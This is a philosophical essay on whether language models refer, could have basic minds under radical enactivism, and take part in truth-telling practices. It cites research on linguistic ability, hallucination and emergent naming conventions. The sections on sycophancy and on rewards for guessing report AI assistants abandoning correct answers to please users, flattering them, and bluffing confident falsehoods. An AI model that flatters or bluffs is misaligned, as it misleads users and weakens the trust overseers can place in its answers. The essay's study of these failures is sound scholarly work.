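Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a serious problem for bibliotechnism. Models seem able to invent a name for something new and then use the name to refer to it. The name can't inherit its reference from the training text, because nobody who wrote that text used it for that thing.

Suppose a model writes a program for a user and calls one of its functions "mend_dates". Later it writes a warning that mend_dates fails on 29 February. The warning is true or false, and it is about a function that didn't exist until the model wrote it.

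According to Lederman and Mahowald, we could explain such cases easily if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. The model would have intended to name the function and would now believe that the function fails on that date. They connect this explanation with interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it is rational and has them. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count novel reference as evidence that models have beliefs, though they don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true. A bibliotechnist could complicate her theory to cover these cases, but Lederman and Mahowald think this would undermine the reasons for holding it.

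Defenders of the exchange view have a better reply if they appeal to programming practice instead of the name's history. In programming, a name at the head of a block of code stands for that block, so any programmer can find out what "mend_dates" refers to. Nobody needs to have used the name before, and the model needn't have intended anything. Similarly, a hospital computer produces a new name for a patient when it assigns them the number 40817, and nobody thinks the computer has intentions.

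This explains how the name gets its reference, but it explains the warning less well. The hospital computer doesn't go on to produce statements for the staff about patient 40817, whereas a model can use the name it introduced and withdraw the warning when the user shows that the function works. Supporters of REC don't have to accept interpretationism, and Hutto and Satne have argued that observers' ascriptions can't be the source of content. But if ascribing claims to a model helps to explain what it writes next, supporters of REC can't refuse to ascribe them on the grounds that Myin and van den Herik gave for vervets.

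### A theorem that nobody has read

In the 1940s the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 the company shared an AI-generated disproof, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model, and presents ten further results on open problems. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments for these ten results, people then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model afterwards formalised the results in a language a computer can check.

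Such an argument presumably existed for a time, perhaps only minutes, before any human read it. If a text has content only once a reader interprets it, the argument was neither right nor wrong during that time. This is hard to believe, because a mathematician who checks the argument takes herself to be finding out whether it was already right. Someone who thinks a text gets its content from earlier writers can say the argument was already right, since all its terms have a history in mathematics. But that doesn't explain whose claim it was, since no earlier writer had made it.

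*A Categorical Analysis* faces a similar difficulty. It defines the human set as what a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable texts. If this covers only what the texts already report, a new and correct disproof counts as a hallucination until somebody publishes it. If it also covers everything an ideal mathematician could deduce from the texts, the disproof was already in the set, but the standard for a sound answer no longer depends on what any actual person has read.

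The best reply is that a text can be correct without being anybody's claim. REC requires that people can judge an act correct or incorrect in its setting, but not that anyone has already done so. The conjecture had such a setting, because mathematicians had asked the question and knew what would count as an answer. The model's text could therefore be a correct answer before people put it forward as a claim. Similarly, a program that computes digits of pi overnight can print a wrong digit before anyone checks it, and nobody concludes from this that the program has beliefs about pi.

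The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians can prove in advance that the program's method is sound, and so can vouch for its digits without looking at them, but nobody could vouch for the disproof this way. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. An unknown amateur's proof also needs expert review, yet it is her claim from the moment she writes it down. So the need for review doesn't show that the model's result needs mathematicians before it can be anyone's claim, as a defender of the exchange view might argue. Review explains why others should believe a result, but we still need a reason to treat the model differently from the amateur.

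Formalisation reduces the human part further, because a proof-checking program can verify every step without anyone reading the argument. People still have to pose the question, choose the checker's rules, and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Defenders of the exchange view can therefore still argue that the proof belongs to a human practice, but they can no longer argue that it gets its content from being read.

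### Messages between models

Suppose one agent tests the program with the date function and sends another agent the message "mend_dates fails on 29 February". The second agent rewrites the function, and no person opens the log. The exchange view can treat this message like the unread theorem. The message is an English sentence, a person ordered the work, and any programmer could check whether the message was correct.

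*A Categorical Analysis* replies to cases like this that "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding". It also treats the results of web searches and of running code as further text for people to interpret. But the second agent acts on the message without anyone interpreting it, and may break a working function if the message is false. A supporter of REC can answer that vervets' calls also change what other vervets do, without having content. On this account, the message corresponds to the fault but doesn't represent it unless people are involved.

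This answer is less convincing if the second agent replies that the test used the wrong calendar, and the first agent repeats the test and withdraws its message. The two now seem to be assessing a claim. Arai and Tsugawa could accept this, because they say that truth and meaning can emerge between a model and an artificial interlocutor. They also discuss a form of training in which models rate one another's responses without humans. This is a natural extension of the idea that content belongs to the exchange, but it gives up the idea that content doesn't belong to the models, since only models take part.

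Now suppose the agents start writing "K7" for faults of this kind. If one of them explained the term in English, a person could trace its meaning to human language. But models might also settle on it by using it, much as they settle on shared names in some experiments. Then neither earlier writers nor human readers would have given "K7" its meaning. A defender of the exchange view could say "K7" is only a signal, like a vervet's call. But if two human programmers had come to use "K7" in the same way, we would say their messages were true or false. The messages could be identical in the two cases, so the defender would have to explain the difference by something the programmers have and the models lack.

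## Whether a language model could have a basic mind

Two programmers who call a fault "K7" have seen, handled and remembered things since infancy. If this is why their messages can be true or false, while identical messages between two language model agents are only signals, it matters whether the agents could have basic minds too. Many enactivists would say no, because a model isn't alive. Hutto and Myin can't answer so quickly, because they explain basic minds by a history of selection and interaction, and a trained model has a history too, though perhaps of the wrong kind.

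### The history that REC asks for

Hutto and Myin consider teleosemantics, the evolutionary approach to mental content, the best choice for anyone who hopes to explain intentionality naturalistically. They keep its account of evolved functions but reject its claim that those functions give rise to content.

The history is meant to explain why an organism is directed at an object and not the reverse. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) point out in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content* that covariation runs in both directions. A state of the frog's eye carries information about the fly, but the fly carries information about the eye in the same sense. Yet we say only that the frog is directed at the fly. For Hutto and Satne, the difference is that the frog uses the state of its eye to catch flies, and that catching them kept its ancestors alive. Soutif and Márquez,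 in *On Ur-intentionality*, doubt that functions alone can explain the difference. They argue that teleosemantics loses significant features of basic cognition once Hutto and Myin have removed the representations.

According to *Behaviourism Redux*, Hutto and Satne appeal to what an organism has learned as well as to its evolutionary history. Hutto and Myin say in *Evolving Enactivism*, as quoted in *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno 2024), that individual learning creates new norms for perceiving and acting through "an ontogenetic process of selection by consequences". For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever keeps pressing because of what happened the last few times, even though its ancestors never saw a lever. If a norm can be this recent, a language model's lack of ancestors doesn't by itself rule out its having a basic mind.

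### Training as selection

Each step of pretraining shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error. Suppose that after many steps, some part of the network tracks whether a quotation is still open, because doing so reduced the error. That looks like a function, and anything with a function can malfunction. If a stray mark sets this part off and the model closes a quotation that nobody opened, something has gone wrong, much as it does when a frog snaps at a drifting seed.

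The comparison with selection is loose in one respect. Evolution produces variants and keeps those that work, and so, roughly, does the rat. Pretraining calculates an improvement without trying out alternatives. Reinforcement learning is closer. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and training rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. If solution $i$ gets the score $r_i$, its advantage is

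$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. With two right answers scoring 1 and two wrong ones scoring 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, there is nothing to choose between them and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model produces variants, and their consequences decide which tendencies become stronger. It is hard to see why this shouldn't count as selection by consequences, although Hutto and Myin have not applied their phrase to it themselves.

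### What the responses would be directed at

A history of selection gives a system a target only if it selects for something in particular. Pretraining selects for matching text, so if everyone had always written that Sydney was Australia's capital, it would have favoured "Sydney" wherever parliament sat. By contrast, a frog's ancestors needed food that actually nourished them. So pretraining may direct a model at patterns in text, but it gives us little reason to say that it directs the model at Canberra.

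A defender of the model could object that the frog, too, deals directly only with patterns of light on its retina. We still say that the frog targets flies, because flies explain why its response survived. The city of Canberra likewise helps to explain why people wrote "Canberra", and so why the model's response survived. But an explanation of the frog's response has to include flies, because the frog gets its food from flies and not from patterns of light, while the survival of the model's response in pretraining can be explained by the text alone.

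Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno report that the philosopher Mark Rowlands shares Thompson's worry about how the fly appears to the frog, since the frog's mechanism responds in the same way to undetached fly parts. But a frog never meets a fly without its parts, so the difference doesn't matter in the frog's life. Text, by contrast, sometimes describes the world wrongly, and pretraining then rewards the model for predicting the text anyway.

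Later training can add other targets. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, success depends on whether the program works rather than on whether it resembles what people have written. When they reward high ratings, they select for approval. This only slightly resembles the sensitivity to approval in Satne's sketch of how children join social practices. A child who sees her mother frown may be more careful near stoves from then on, whereas a chatbot may apologise to an annoyed user without any change to its parameters.

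### Organisms and designers

Even if part of a network has a function, the model might not be directed at anything. A heart, for example, has a function but isn't directed at anything. In a passage that Abramova and Villalobos quote, Hutto says that intentionality is an attitude the whole organism expresses in its behaviour and that it doesn't belong to the organism's inner states. On this view, anyone who argues that a language model has a basic mind has to identify the whole that corresponds to the frog.

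People also object that a model's targets are not its own, because developers chose them. But breeders selected sheepdogs for the breeders' own purposes, and sheepdogs are still directed at sheep, so a standard set by somebody else can't be enough to rule out directedness. Dogs, however, had targets of their own before anyone wanted them to herd, whereas models had none before developers built them. A thermostat has only the target its designer gave it and the mechanism its designer drew up. Models fall between the two, because their developers choose the score but don't design the responses that earn it, and often can't say what those responses are.

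### Flames, pendulums and frogs

Abramova and Villalobos doubt that directedness distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. They begin with specificity, the tendency to respond to some things and not to others. Water mixes with wine and not with oil, but nobody thinks that water has a mind. An enactivist may reply that the water doesn't survive as water, whereas a bacterium stays a bacterium. But an iron bowl reacts selectively with water and oxygen when it rusts, and it is still a bowl. If the enactivist then objects that the bowl is passive, Abramova and Villalobos point to candle flames and stars, which sustain themselves through their own reactions. Hutto and Satne must either grant Ur-intentionality to a candle flame or explain why it starts with living, behaving organisms.

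Abramova and Villalobos also reject directedness. A pendulum returns to the centre whichever way we push it, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said that it seeks the centre. A thermostat adds feedback, a greenhouse regulates three or four variables, such as temperature and humidity, and Ashby's Homeostat, an electromagnetic device, could rearrange its own feedback when a variable went out of bounds. Living things combine many such mechanisms, which interfere with one another, and they also fall apart if energy stops flowing through them. An observer who watches a dehydrated animal walk to the kitchen and drink will naturally say that it went there to drink. Abramova and Villalobos think that the observer has good grounds for saying this but is mistaken, because the purpose is only an appearance, as when the sun seems to go round the earth.

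They add, following the biologist Humberto Maturana, that even the distinction between a creature and its environment depends on the observer's position. An animal's movements affect what reaches its eye, which in turn affects how it moves. We say that the animal is directed outwards because we observe from the part of this loop outside its body, whereas an observer in the gap between two of its neurons would take that gap to be the environment.

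If they are right, neither a language model nor a frog has directedness. The two would still differ greatly, because a server, like a thermostat, can lose power and be restarted later, while a frog without energy decomposes. But on this account, that difference makes the frog an unusual kind of machine without making it really directed at flies.

Hutto and Myin have a fairly good reply to Abramova and Villalobos. The objection mostly compares how systems behave now, whereas REC's account depends on why they came to behave that way. Frogs respond as they do because catching the right things helped their ancestors to leave descendants. Flames, pendulums and stars have no such history, but trained models have a similar one, since their responses also exist because earlier ones succeeded. To exclude models, Hutto and Myin would have to add that the history must belong to an organism, which again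 raises the question of why basic minds must start with organisms.

### Learning by exploring

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno accept Ur-intentionality but think that inherited functions don't explain how an individual animal comes to aim at anything. A child can be born with a healthy brain and still never speak if nobody talks to her. They turn to the theory of "direct learning" from ecological psychology, the tradition that James and Eleanor Gibson founded. On this theory, a learner comes to attend to better sources of information in the world rather than building up an inner description of it.

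Their example is intercepting a moving object. A novice may go by its noise or its shadow. An expert relies on a quantity called tau, the ratio of the object's size in the visual field to the rate at which that size is growing:

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha}{d\alpha/dt}$$

where $\alpha$ is the visual angle that the object takes up. If a ball takes up 2 degrees and is growing by 4 degrees a second, it will arrive in about half a second, provided that its speed stays the same. The expert doesn't need to know how big the ball is or how far away. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno say that she becomes directed at her target by moving from less specific information to information like this. They cite experiments on pole balancing, on punching falling balls and on intercepting objects from the side.

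A model in pretraining also comes to use better cues. Its early predictions may reflect little more than how common each word is, while later ones may depend on a question many sentences back. But the model doesn't explore as the catcher does when she moves and sees how the ball's image changes. Its predictions don't change the next line of the document. This gives supporters of REC a reason that doesn't depend on metabolism or ancestry to deny that a text-trained model has a basic mind. It is probably the best reason open to them, but it applies only to systems that have learned in this passive way.

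The theory of direct learning also doesn't explain where goals come from. It explains how the ball player gets better at catching the ball, but she already wants to catch it. Evolution can explain how animals came to have goals, but a model gets its goals from its developers. The animal case suggests that the ecological account supplements biological function and can't replace it.

### Three conditions for agency

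Barandiaran and Almendros require more than a history. They use an account of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues published in 2009 after comparing definitions from robotics, software engineering, philosophy and psychology. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms. Based on this idea, the account sets three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them.

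The condition of individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and in doing so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. The bacterium does this through its metabolism, whereas a language model depends on people to build and maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the parameters or the text passing through them. It could hardly be the hardware, because the hardware's continued existence doesn't depend on what it computes or whether it computes anything.

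Normativity requires that the system's own activity determine what is good or bad for it, as the bacterium's metabolism does with sugar. Nothing that a model writes puts its existence at risk, and its error measure comes from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite behavioural evidence that models can often find their mistakes when asked but never notice them unprompted. This no longer holds for current reasoning models, which often stop in the middle of a calculation to correct an earlier step. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss the training of reasoning models, and say that it gives a model's output the structure of purposeful work without any concern for whether the work succeeds. Their case therefore rests on where the norms come from, and better self-correction wouldn't change it.

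Barandiaran and Almendros's last condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system has to be the source of what it does. A hospital patient benefits when a nurse looks after him, but he isn't the one acting. A language model responds only when prompted, but they think it fails this condition only partially, since each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. They compare the model to something rolling downhill that can reshape the slope as it goes.

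This account doesn't require metabolism. A person is also a web of habits, which persist because she exercises them. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher, for example, struggles over a paragraph partly because of who she has become by writing others. In principle, then, an artificial system whose habits sustained themselves might have a basic mind. Current models don't come close, because their parameters stay fixed after training, so answering more questions doesn't strengthen their habits.

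Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations, which machines perform, from actions, which agents perform, and use "task" for whatever can be either. Writing a summary, for example, is a task that a person does as an action and a language model does as an operation. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", and also a library that talks, because it makes the record of human writing available in conversation. The user treats it as a partner, much as people rehearse an argument with an absent friend, although ChatGPT actually produces replies. They also suggest that the models have second-hand intentionality, which comes from their training texts, and third-hand intentionality when they continue from text they have produced themselves.

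Hutto and Myin can't simply adopt this verdict, because individuality and normativity both rest on self-maintenance, which REC doesn't rely on. A model could fail both conditions and still be directed at something in REC's sense. But if Hutto wants directedness to belong to whole organisms, he needs an account of what makes an organism a whole, and the individuality condition is the obvious candidate.

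### Froese's dilemma

In 2023, Tom Froese joined Durt and colleagues in arguing against AI understanding. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he now argues that enactivists face a dilemma. They have long held that human-level competence with language requires the meaningful perspective of a living being, but language models are as competent as people, or nearly so. Either the models make sense of things without a living body, or linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making.

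Froese chooses the first option and gives two reasons, one of which concerns the evidence that enactivists used to rely on. In 2024, Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson claimed that no AI system came close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. Froese says that much of the support for this claim came from the failures of earlier AI, and that models have now overcome the problem of common sense in practice. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe a tacit agreement between philosophers and engineers that machines could play chess, but that open conversation, jokes and common sense belonged to creatures with bodies. Language models then passed the tests that researchers had designed to be hard for them. This should at least trouble anyone who took the earlier failures as evidence that a body was necessary.

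His other reason concerns the claim by Frank, Gleiser and Thompson that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. Froese thinks the second option endangers that claim, because it allows a system to have the competence without the experience. He would rather recognise models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a technological form of embodiment, and ask which features of sense-making depend on organic life. But embodiment in a loose sense is easy to attribute. Barandiaran and Almendros also speak of a model's textual and computational bodies, and they still deny that it is an agent. In the enactive tradition, something has to matter to a sense-maker, and competence alone doesn't show that anything matters to a model.

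Those who prefer the second option can say that people did the sense-making and models reuse the results. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that ChatGPT can organise words around mothers, mice or forests only because people left traces of doing so in their writing. Similarly, a calculator can multiply without having learned to count. Birhane and McGann draw a comparison with artificial flight, which works quite differently from animal flight.

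The same comparison weakens Froese's second reason. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but birds still need to flap theirs. Similarly, human speech may depend entirely on lived experience even if another system gets similar results by a different method. Enactivists would have to give up the claim that such competence is impossible without experience, but they could keep their claim about people. They could no longer treat a person's fluent speech as proof that it depends on experience, and would need other evidence. That seems a smaller concession than crediting a system with concerns because of what it writes.

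Hutto and Myin should find the second option even easier to accept, since they never explained conversation by sense-making and have no such explanation to withdraw. But they face a dilemma of their own, because they say that people enter truth-telling practices through basic abilities. If a model converses fluently, then either training has given it such abilities, or people can have fluent conversations with something that isn't taking part in those practices.

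### Tools and robot bodies

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which Barandiaran and Almendros mention as a reason questions about agency have become pressing. It works on a virtual computer, where it can look at web pages, click, type and run code. If a user asks it to book a restaurant table for Friday, it might click on the date, see that the restaurant is closed, and try Saturday.

A model that labels photographs lacks the loop in which an agent's actions change what it senses and so shape what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros say the same of systems that process images as well as text, but ChatGPT Agent has such a loop, though only with a computer screen. The loop matters in practice because a system that sees what its last step did can correct some of its mistakes. They imagine a kitchen robot that follows a recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and puts a mixture of eggshells,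 salt and flour in the fridge. If a job has fifty steps, each succeeds 98 per cent of the time and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance of finishing without one is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent.

REC describes basic cognition as interaction that extends over time, and booking a table this way fits that description better than answering a question about Australia. But REC also requires that past interactions explain the present ones. If OpenAI had merely connected a text-trained model to a browser, its skill with web pages would come from reading about them, and the booking itself would not change the model's parameters. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. An agent that keeps a file of notes is in much the same position. If developers had instead let the model try thousands of bookings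 and rewarded the successful ones, the results of its earlier clicks would explain how it clicks now. A model with that history has a much better claim to be directed at something beyond text, if only at buttons and forms.

When a model controls a robot, its possible targets include physical objects such as cups and doors. Barandiaran and Almendros mention models that combine vision, language and action. They think such models could bring AI much closer to what embodied theories of mind demand, but say it is too early to judge the results. Developers typically build these systems by taking a model already trained on text and images and training it further on recordings of robots moving, until it can turn "pick up the cup" into commands for a robot arm.

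This is roughly the reverse of what happens to a child. She reaches for cups for months before she says "cup", and she then attaches the word to something she can already do. The robot's model learned the word first, along with most of what people have written about cups, and the reaching came later. The robot might therefore have both a basic ability and a command of language that did not grow out of it. If content-involving abilities have to be restructured basic ones, as REC says they are in people, this robot is not much better placed than a chatbot to have content.

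A defender of the robot can reply that the further training changes some of the same parameters that produce its sentences, so what it says about cups may come to depend on having learned to grip them. People also learn some words before the matching skills. A woman may read about reef knots before she ties one, and understand the book better afterwards, but she had used her hands for years before she could read. A clearer test would be a robot that first learned to handle objects, then learned words from people who pointed at the objects, named them and corrected its mistakes. If it then said that the cup was on the shelf, Hutto and Myin could not object that its words had no basic abilities behind them, and would have to explain why those abilities must belong to something alive.

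## Whether language models take part in truth-telling practices

A robot that had handled cups before learning the word "cup" would have basic abilities underlying its use of the word, but under REC it would also have to join a practice of making and assessing claims. Chatbots learn words without first handling things, but they already do much that looks like taking part in such a practice, such as answering questions, explaining words and apologising for mistakes.

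Whether language models take part in truth-telling practices depends on what a practice is. In his doctoral thesis, *Talking about Talking*, Van den Herik (2019) says that a recurrent activity is a practice if it meets three conditions: people's behaviour is accountable to public rules or criteria, the activity has a point, and the participants understand that point and use the activity for their own purposes. His examples include making promises and playing chess.

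Some of the abilities that truth-telling requires show in behaviour, although nobody can tell a purpose from a transcript. People who take part can talk about what someone has said, and they correct others and accept correction. They keep to a true claim when a false one would be more welcome, and they adopt the words that others use. Researchers have tested language models on versions of these abilities, though seldom with REC in mind.

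### Talking about talk

Van den Herik argues that a child has to learn metalinguistic skills, which are skills in talking about language, before her communication can be sensitive to content. He explains her words before then as "attentional actions", which direct someone else's attention. A one-year-old who says "dog" gets her father to look at the dog, but she isn't yet sensitive to whether "dog" is correct. Van den Herik considers correcting linguistic mistakes a prime example of a metalinguistic activity.

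In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) set a much harder test. For the 2025 version of their study, they tested four models on the work of a professional linguist. They wrote 90 new sentences and invented 30 small languages of 40 words each, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training text. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

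One test sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a medical cast removed or that she wanted some woman expelled. The task was to identify whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a tree diagram of its grammar for each reading. OpenAI's o1-preview drew both trees correctly. The older GPT-3.5 also identified the sentence as ambiguous, but in both of its trees it labelled "her cast out" or "her cast" as a noun phrase.

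The invented languages tested rules of sound. In one, consonants such as f, v and s doubled between vowels, as in "affo" and "uvvilis". The model o1-preview identified this rule. GPT-4 identified the doubling but placed it before unstressed vowels, although the word list did not mark stress.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
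| Draw a tree for a phrase nested in a phrase of the same kind | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Draw a tree showing where a moved word came from | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Say where in a word a sound rule applies | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

All four models scored nearly perfectly when asked only whether a sentence was ambiguous. But every sentence in that task was ambiguous, so always answering yes would have earned a perfect score. The trees are better evidence, because a model can't draw them correctly just by answering yes.

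But they are evidence of a different skill from the one at issue in REC. In another item, the models had to add a further nested clause to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". The model o1-preview wrote about "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote". This is grammatical and meets the task's requirement, but the prose is now by the philosopher Nietzsche admired instead of Nietzsche himself. Nobody asked the model whether the new sentence was true, which is the question that matters most for reflexivity.

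Most people take part in truth-telling without being able to draw these trees. If someone can draw them, we can safely infer that she can also ask what a word means, since people learn formal analysis years after they learn to ask. A model's training has no such order, so an examiner would have to test separately whether the model can ask what a word means.

Researchers have also changed where they draw the line between models that have metalinguistic abilities and models that lack them. Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023), in *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion*, cited work in which they and Rhodes presented GPT-4 as the first model with these abilities. In 2025, Beguš and colleagues said o1 was the first, and GPT-4 was among the models that mostly failed their tests. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024 and later models are more capable, a supporter of REC would be unwise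 to rely on the items that o1 missed.

### Correcting and accepting correction

In 2003 the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols reported that 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who misnamed familiar objects than at one who named them correctly, and that some of the infants supplied the right word themselves. The longer looks may show only surprise, as a wrong note in a familiar tune can surprise someone who has no concept of a false statement. Supplying the right word is closer to correction, but on van den Herik's account an infant of this age could simply be directing the adult's attention. So even in children, the behaviour alone doesn't show when they begin to treat a word as incorrect.

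A current chatbot will usually object if a user writes that whales are fish, but Birhane and McGann think conversation requires more cooperation than that. People misspeak, hesitate and lose track of what they were saying, and they help one another recover. The two cite research by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues, who found that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. Birhane and McGann invite readers to consider how often a language model has asked them for clarification. They also reproduce a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 in which the answers repeated sexist assumptions, and returning to earlier questions after clearing up a point didn't improve them.

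That was one conversation with an early system, so it is weak evidence about present ones. The figure of 84 seconds also comes from spoken conversation, where people mishear each other and can't reread what was said. A fairer test would give people and models the same mixture of clear and ambiguous written requests and count how often each asked for clarification when it was needed.

Models have also become better at finding their own mistakes. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Reasoning models now often repair a faulty step, but their rewards come mainly from automatic checks in mathematics and programming. A model that can repair a proof may still fail to correct a false claim about a living person, for which no such check exists.

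### True or merely welcome

For a participant in a truth-telling practice, accepting every correction would be as bad as accepting none. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and a user replies, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", the model should keep its answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to give way or to tell users what they would like to hear.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. They also found that people sometimes preferred a persuasive response that agreed with them to a correct one. If developers train a model on such preferences, it learns to agree with users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users.

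Sycophancy is relevant to REC because people who assess claims understand that being popular doesn't make a claim true. To test a model for something like this understanding, an experimenter could challenge its right and wrong answers in the same words. A model that gave up 60 of 100 wrong answers and 60 of 100 right ones would be responding only to the challenge. If it gave up 60 wrong answers but only 5 right ones, its responses would depend on something closely connected with the truth.

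A speaker can be somewhat sycophantic and still take part in truth-telling practices. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a group's plainly wrong judgements about the lengths of lines roughly a third of the time, and nobody concluded that they couldn't make claims. But they could also tell an experimenter afterwards that the group had been wrong. Someone who deferred on every subject to whoever spoke last would hardly be claiming anything.

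### Rewards for guessing

People also tell each other when they don't know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. These arise from both pretraining and the way developers test models.

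The pretraining source would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

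Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies when sorting an even mixture of valid and invalid ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and invalid statements it might produce. The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small.

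Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If a model gets 10 per cent of the sorting wrong and $\delta$ is zero, at least 19.7 per cent of what it writes about birthdays will be wrong. Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

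A language model trained only on error-free text would still produce false birthdays for people. This is a problem for the view that a record of truth-telling is enough to produce a truth-teller.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other gave partial credit. On the nine, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an admission of ignorance or a request for clarification scores zero. This may help to explain why models rarely ask for clarification.

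Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target $t$. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95 per cent sure would gain half a point.

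Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. The comparison suggests that a model can hallucinate and still take part in truth-telling practices, as a student does when she invents the date of a battle. She knows that she is guessing, and she would tell a friend who asked that she had no idea. To be in her position, a model would have to answer differently once it learned that a wrong answer was worse than none. DeepSeek-V3 didn't do this when asked for one man's birthday, but a single question is weak evidence.

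Kalai and colleagues explain how to measure the ability properly, by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across several targets. They don't take the measurement themselves, and they say existing models may or may not pass. Earlier research they cite found that a model's statements about its certainty and its internal activity both carry some information about whether it is right, so there seems to be information that such training could use.

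Myin and van den Herik describe policies that people adopt towards their own claims because others first enforced those policies. A model that reliably kept to its numerical targets would have something like these policies. Somebody else would have chosen the targets, but people often don't set their own standards either. For example, a pharmacist has to be surer of a dose than a guest at a pub quiz has to be of a capital city, and neither of them decides how sure they have to be.

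### Settling on a name

Children also have to adopt the words that others use. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of models would do this without a leader. They repeatedly put 24 copies of a model into random pairs. Both copies in a pair picked a "name" from a list of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the copy's last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention of a larger group.

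At first the copies' choices mostly didn't match. For three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always chose A, because single copies already preferred it. But groups also favoured certain letters when single copies showed no preference, so testing one copy wouldn't have predicted the group's choice.

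Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used a different letter, to see how many it took to overturn an agreement. With Llama 3, 2 per cent of the group was enough in one condition, or about one copy in 48, while with Llama 2 it could take 67 per cent.

These groups clearly formed conventions, but the experiment made it easy. The prompt supplied the list of names and the reward for matching, and every member of a group was a copy of the same language model. A much simpler mathematical model, in which agents only remember words and guess what their next partner will say, shows the same pattern of growing agreement. So this kind of agreement doesn't require the abilities that make language models interesting.

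The letters also didn't name anything. A copy that picked Q when its partner picked M failed to match, but it didn't say anything false. In the terms Myin and van den Herik use for vervets, the game has a standard of success but not of truth.

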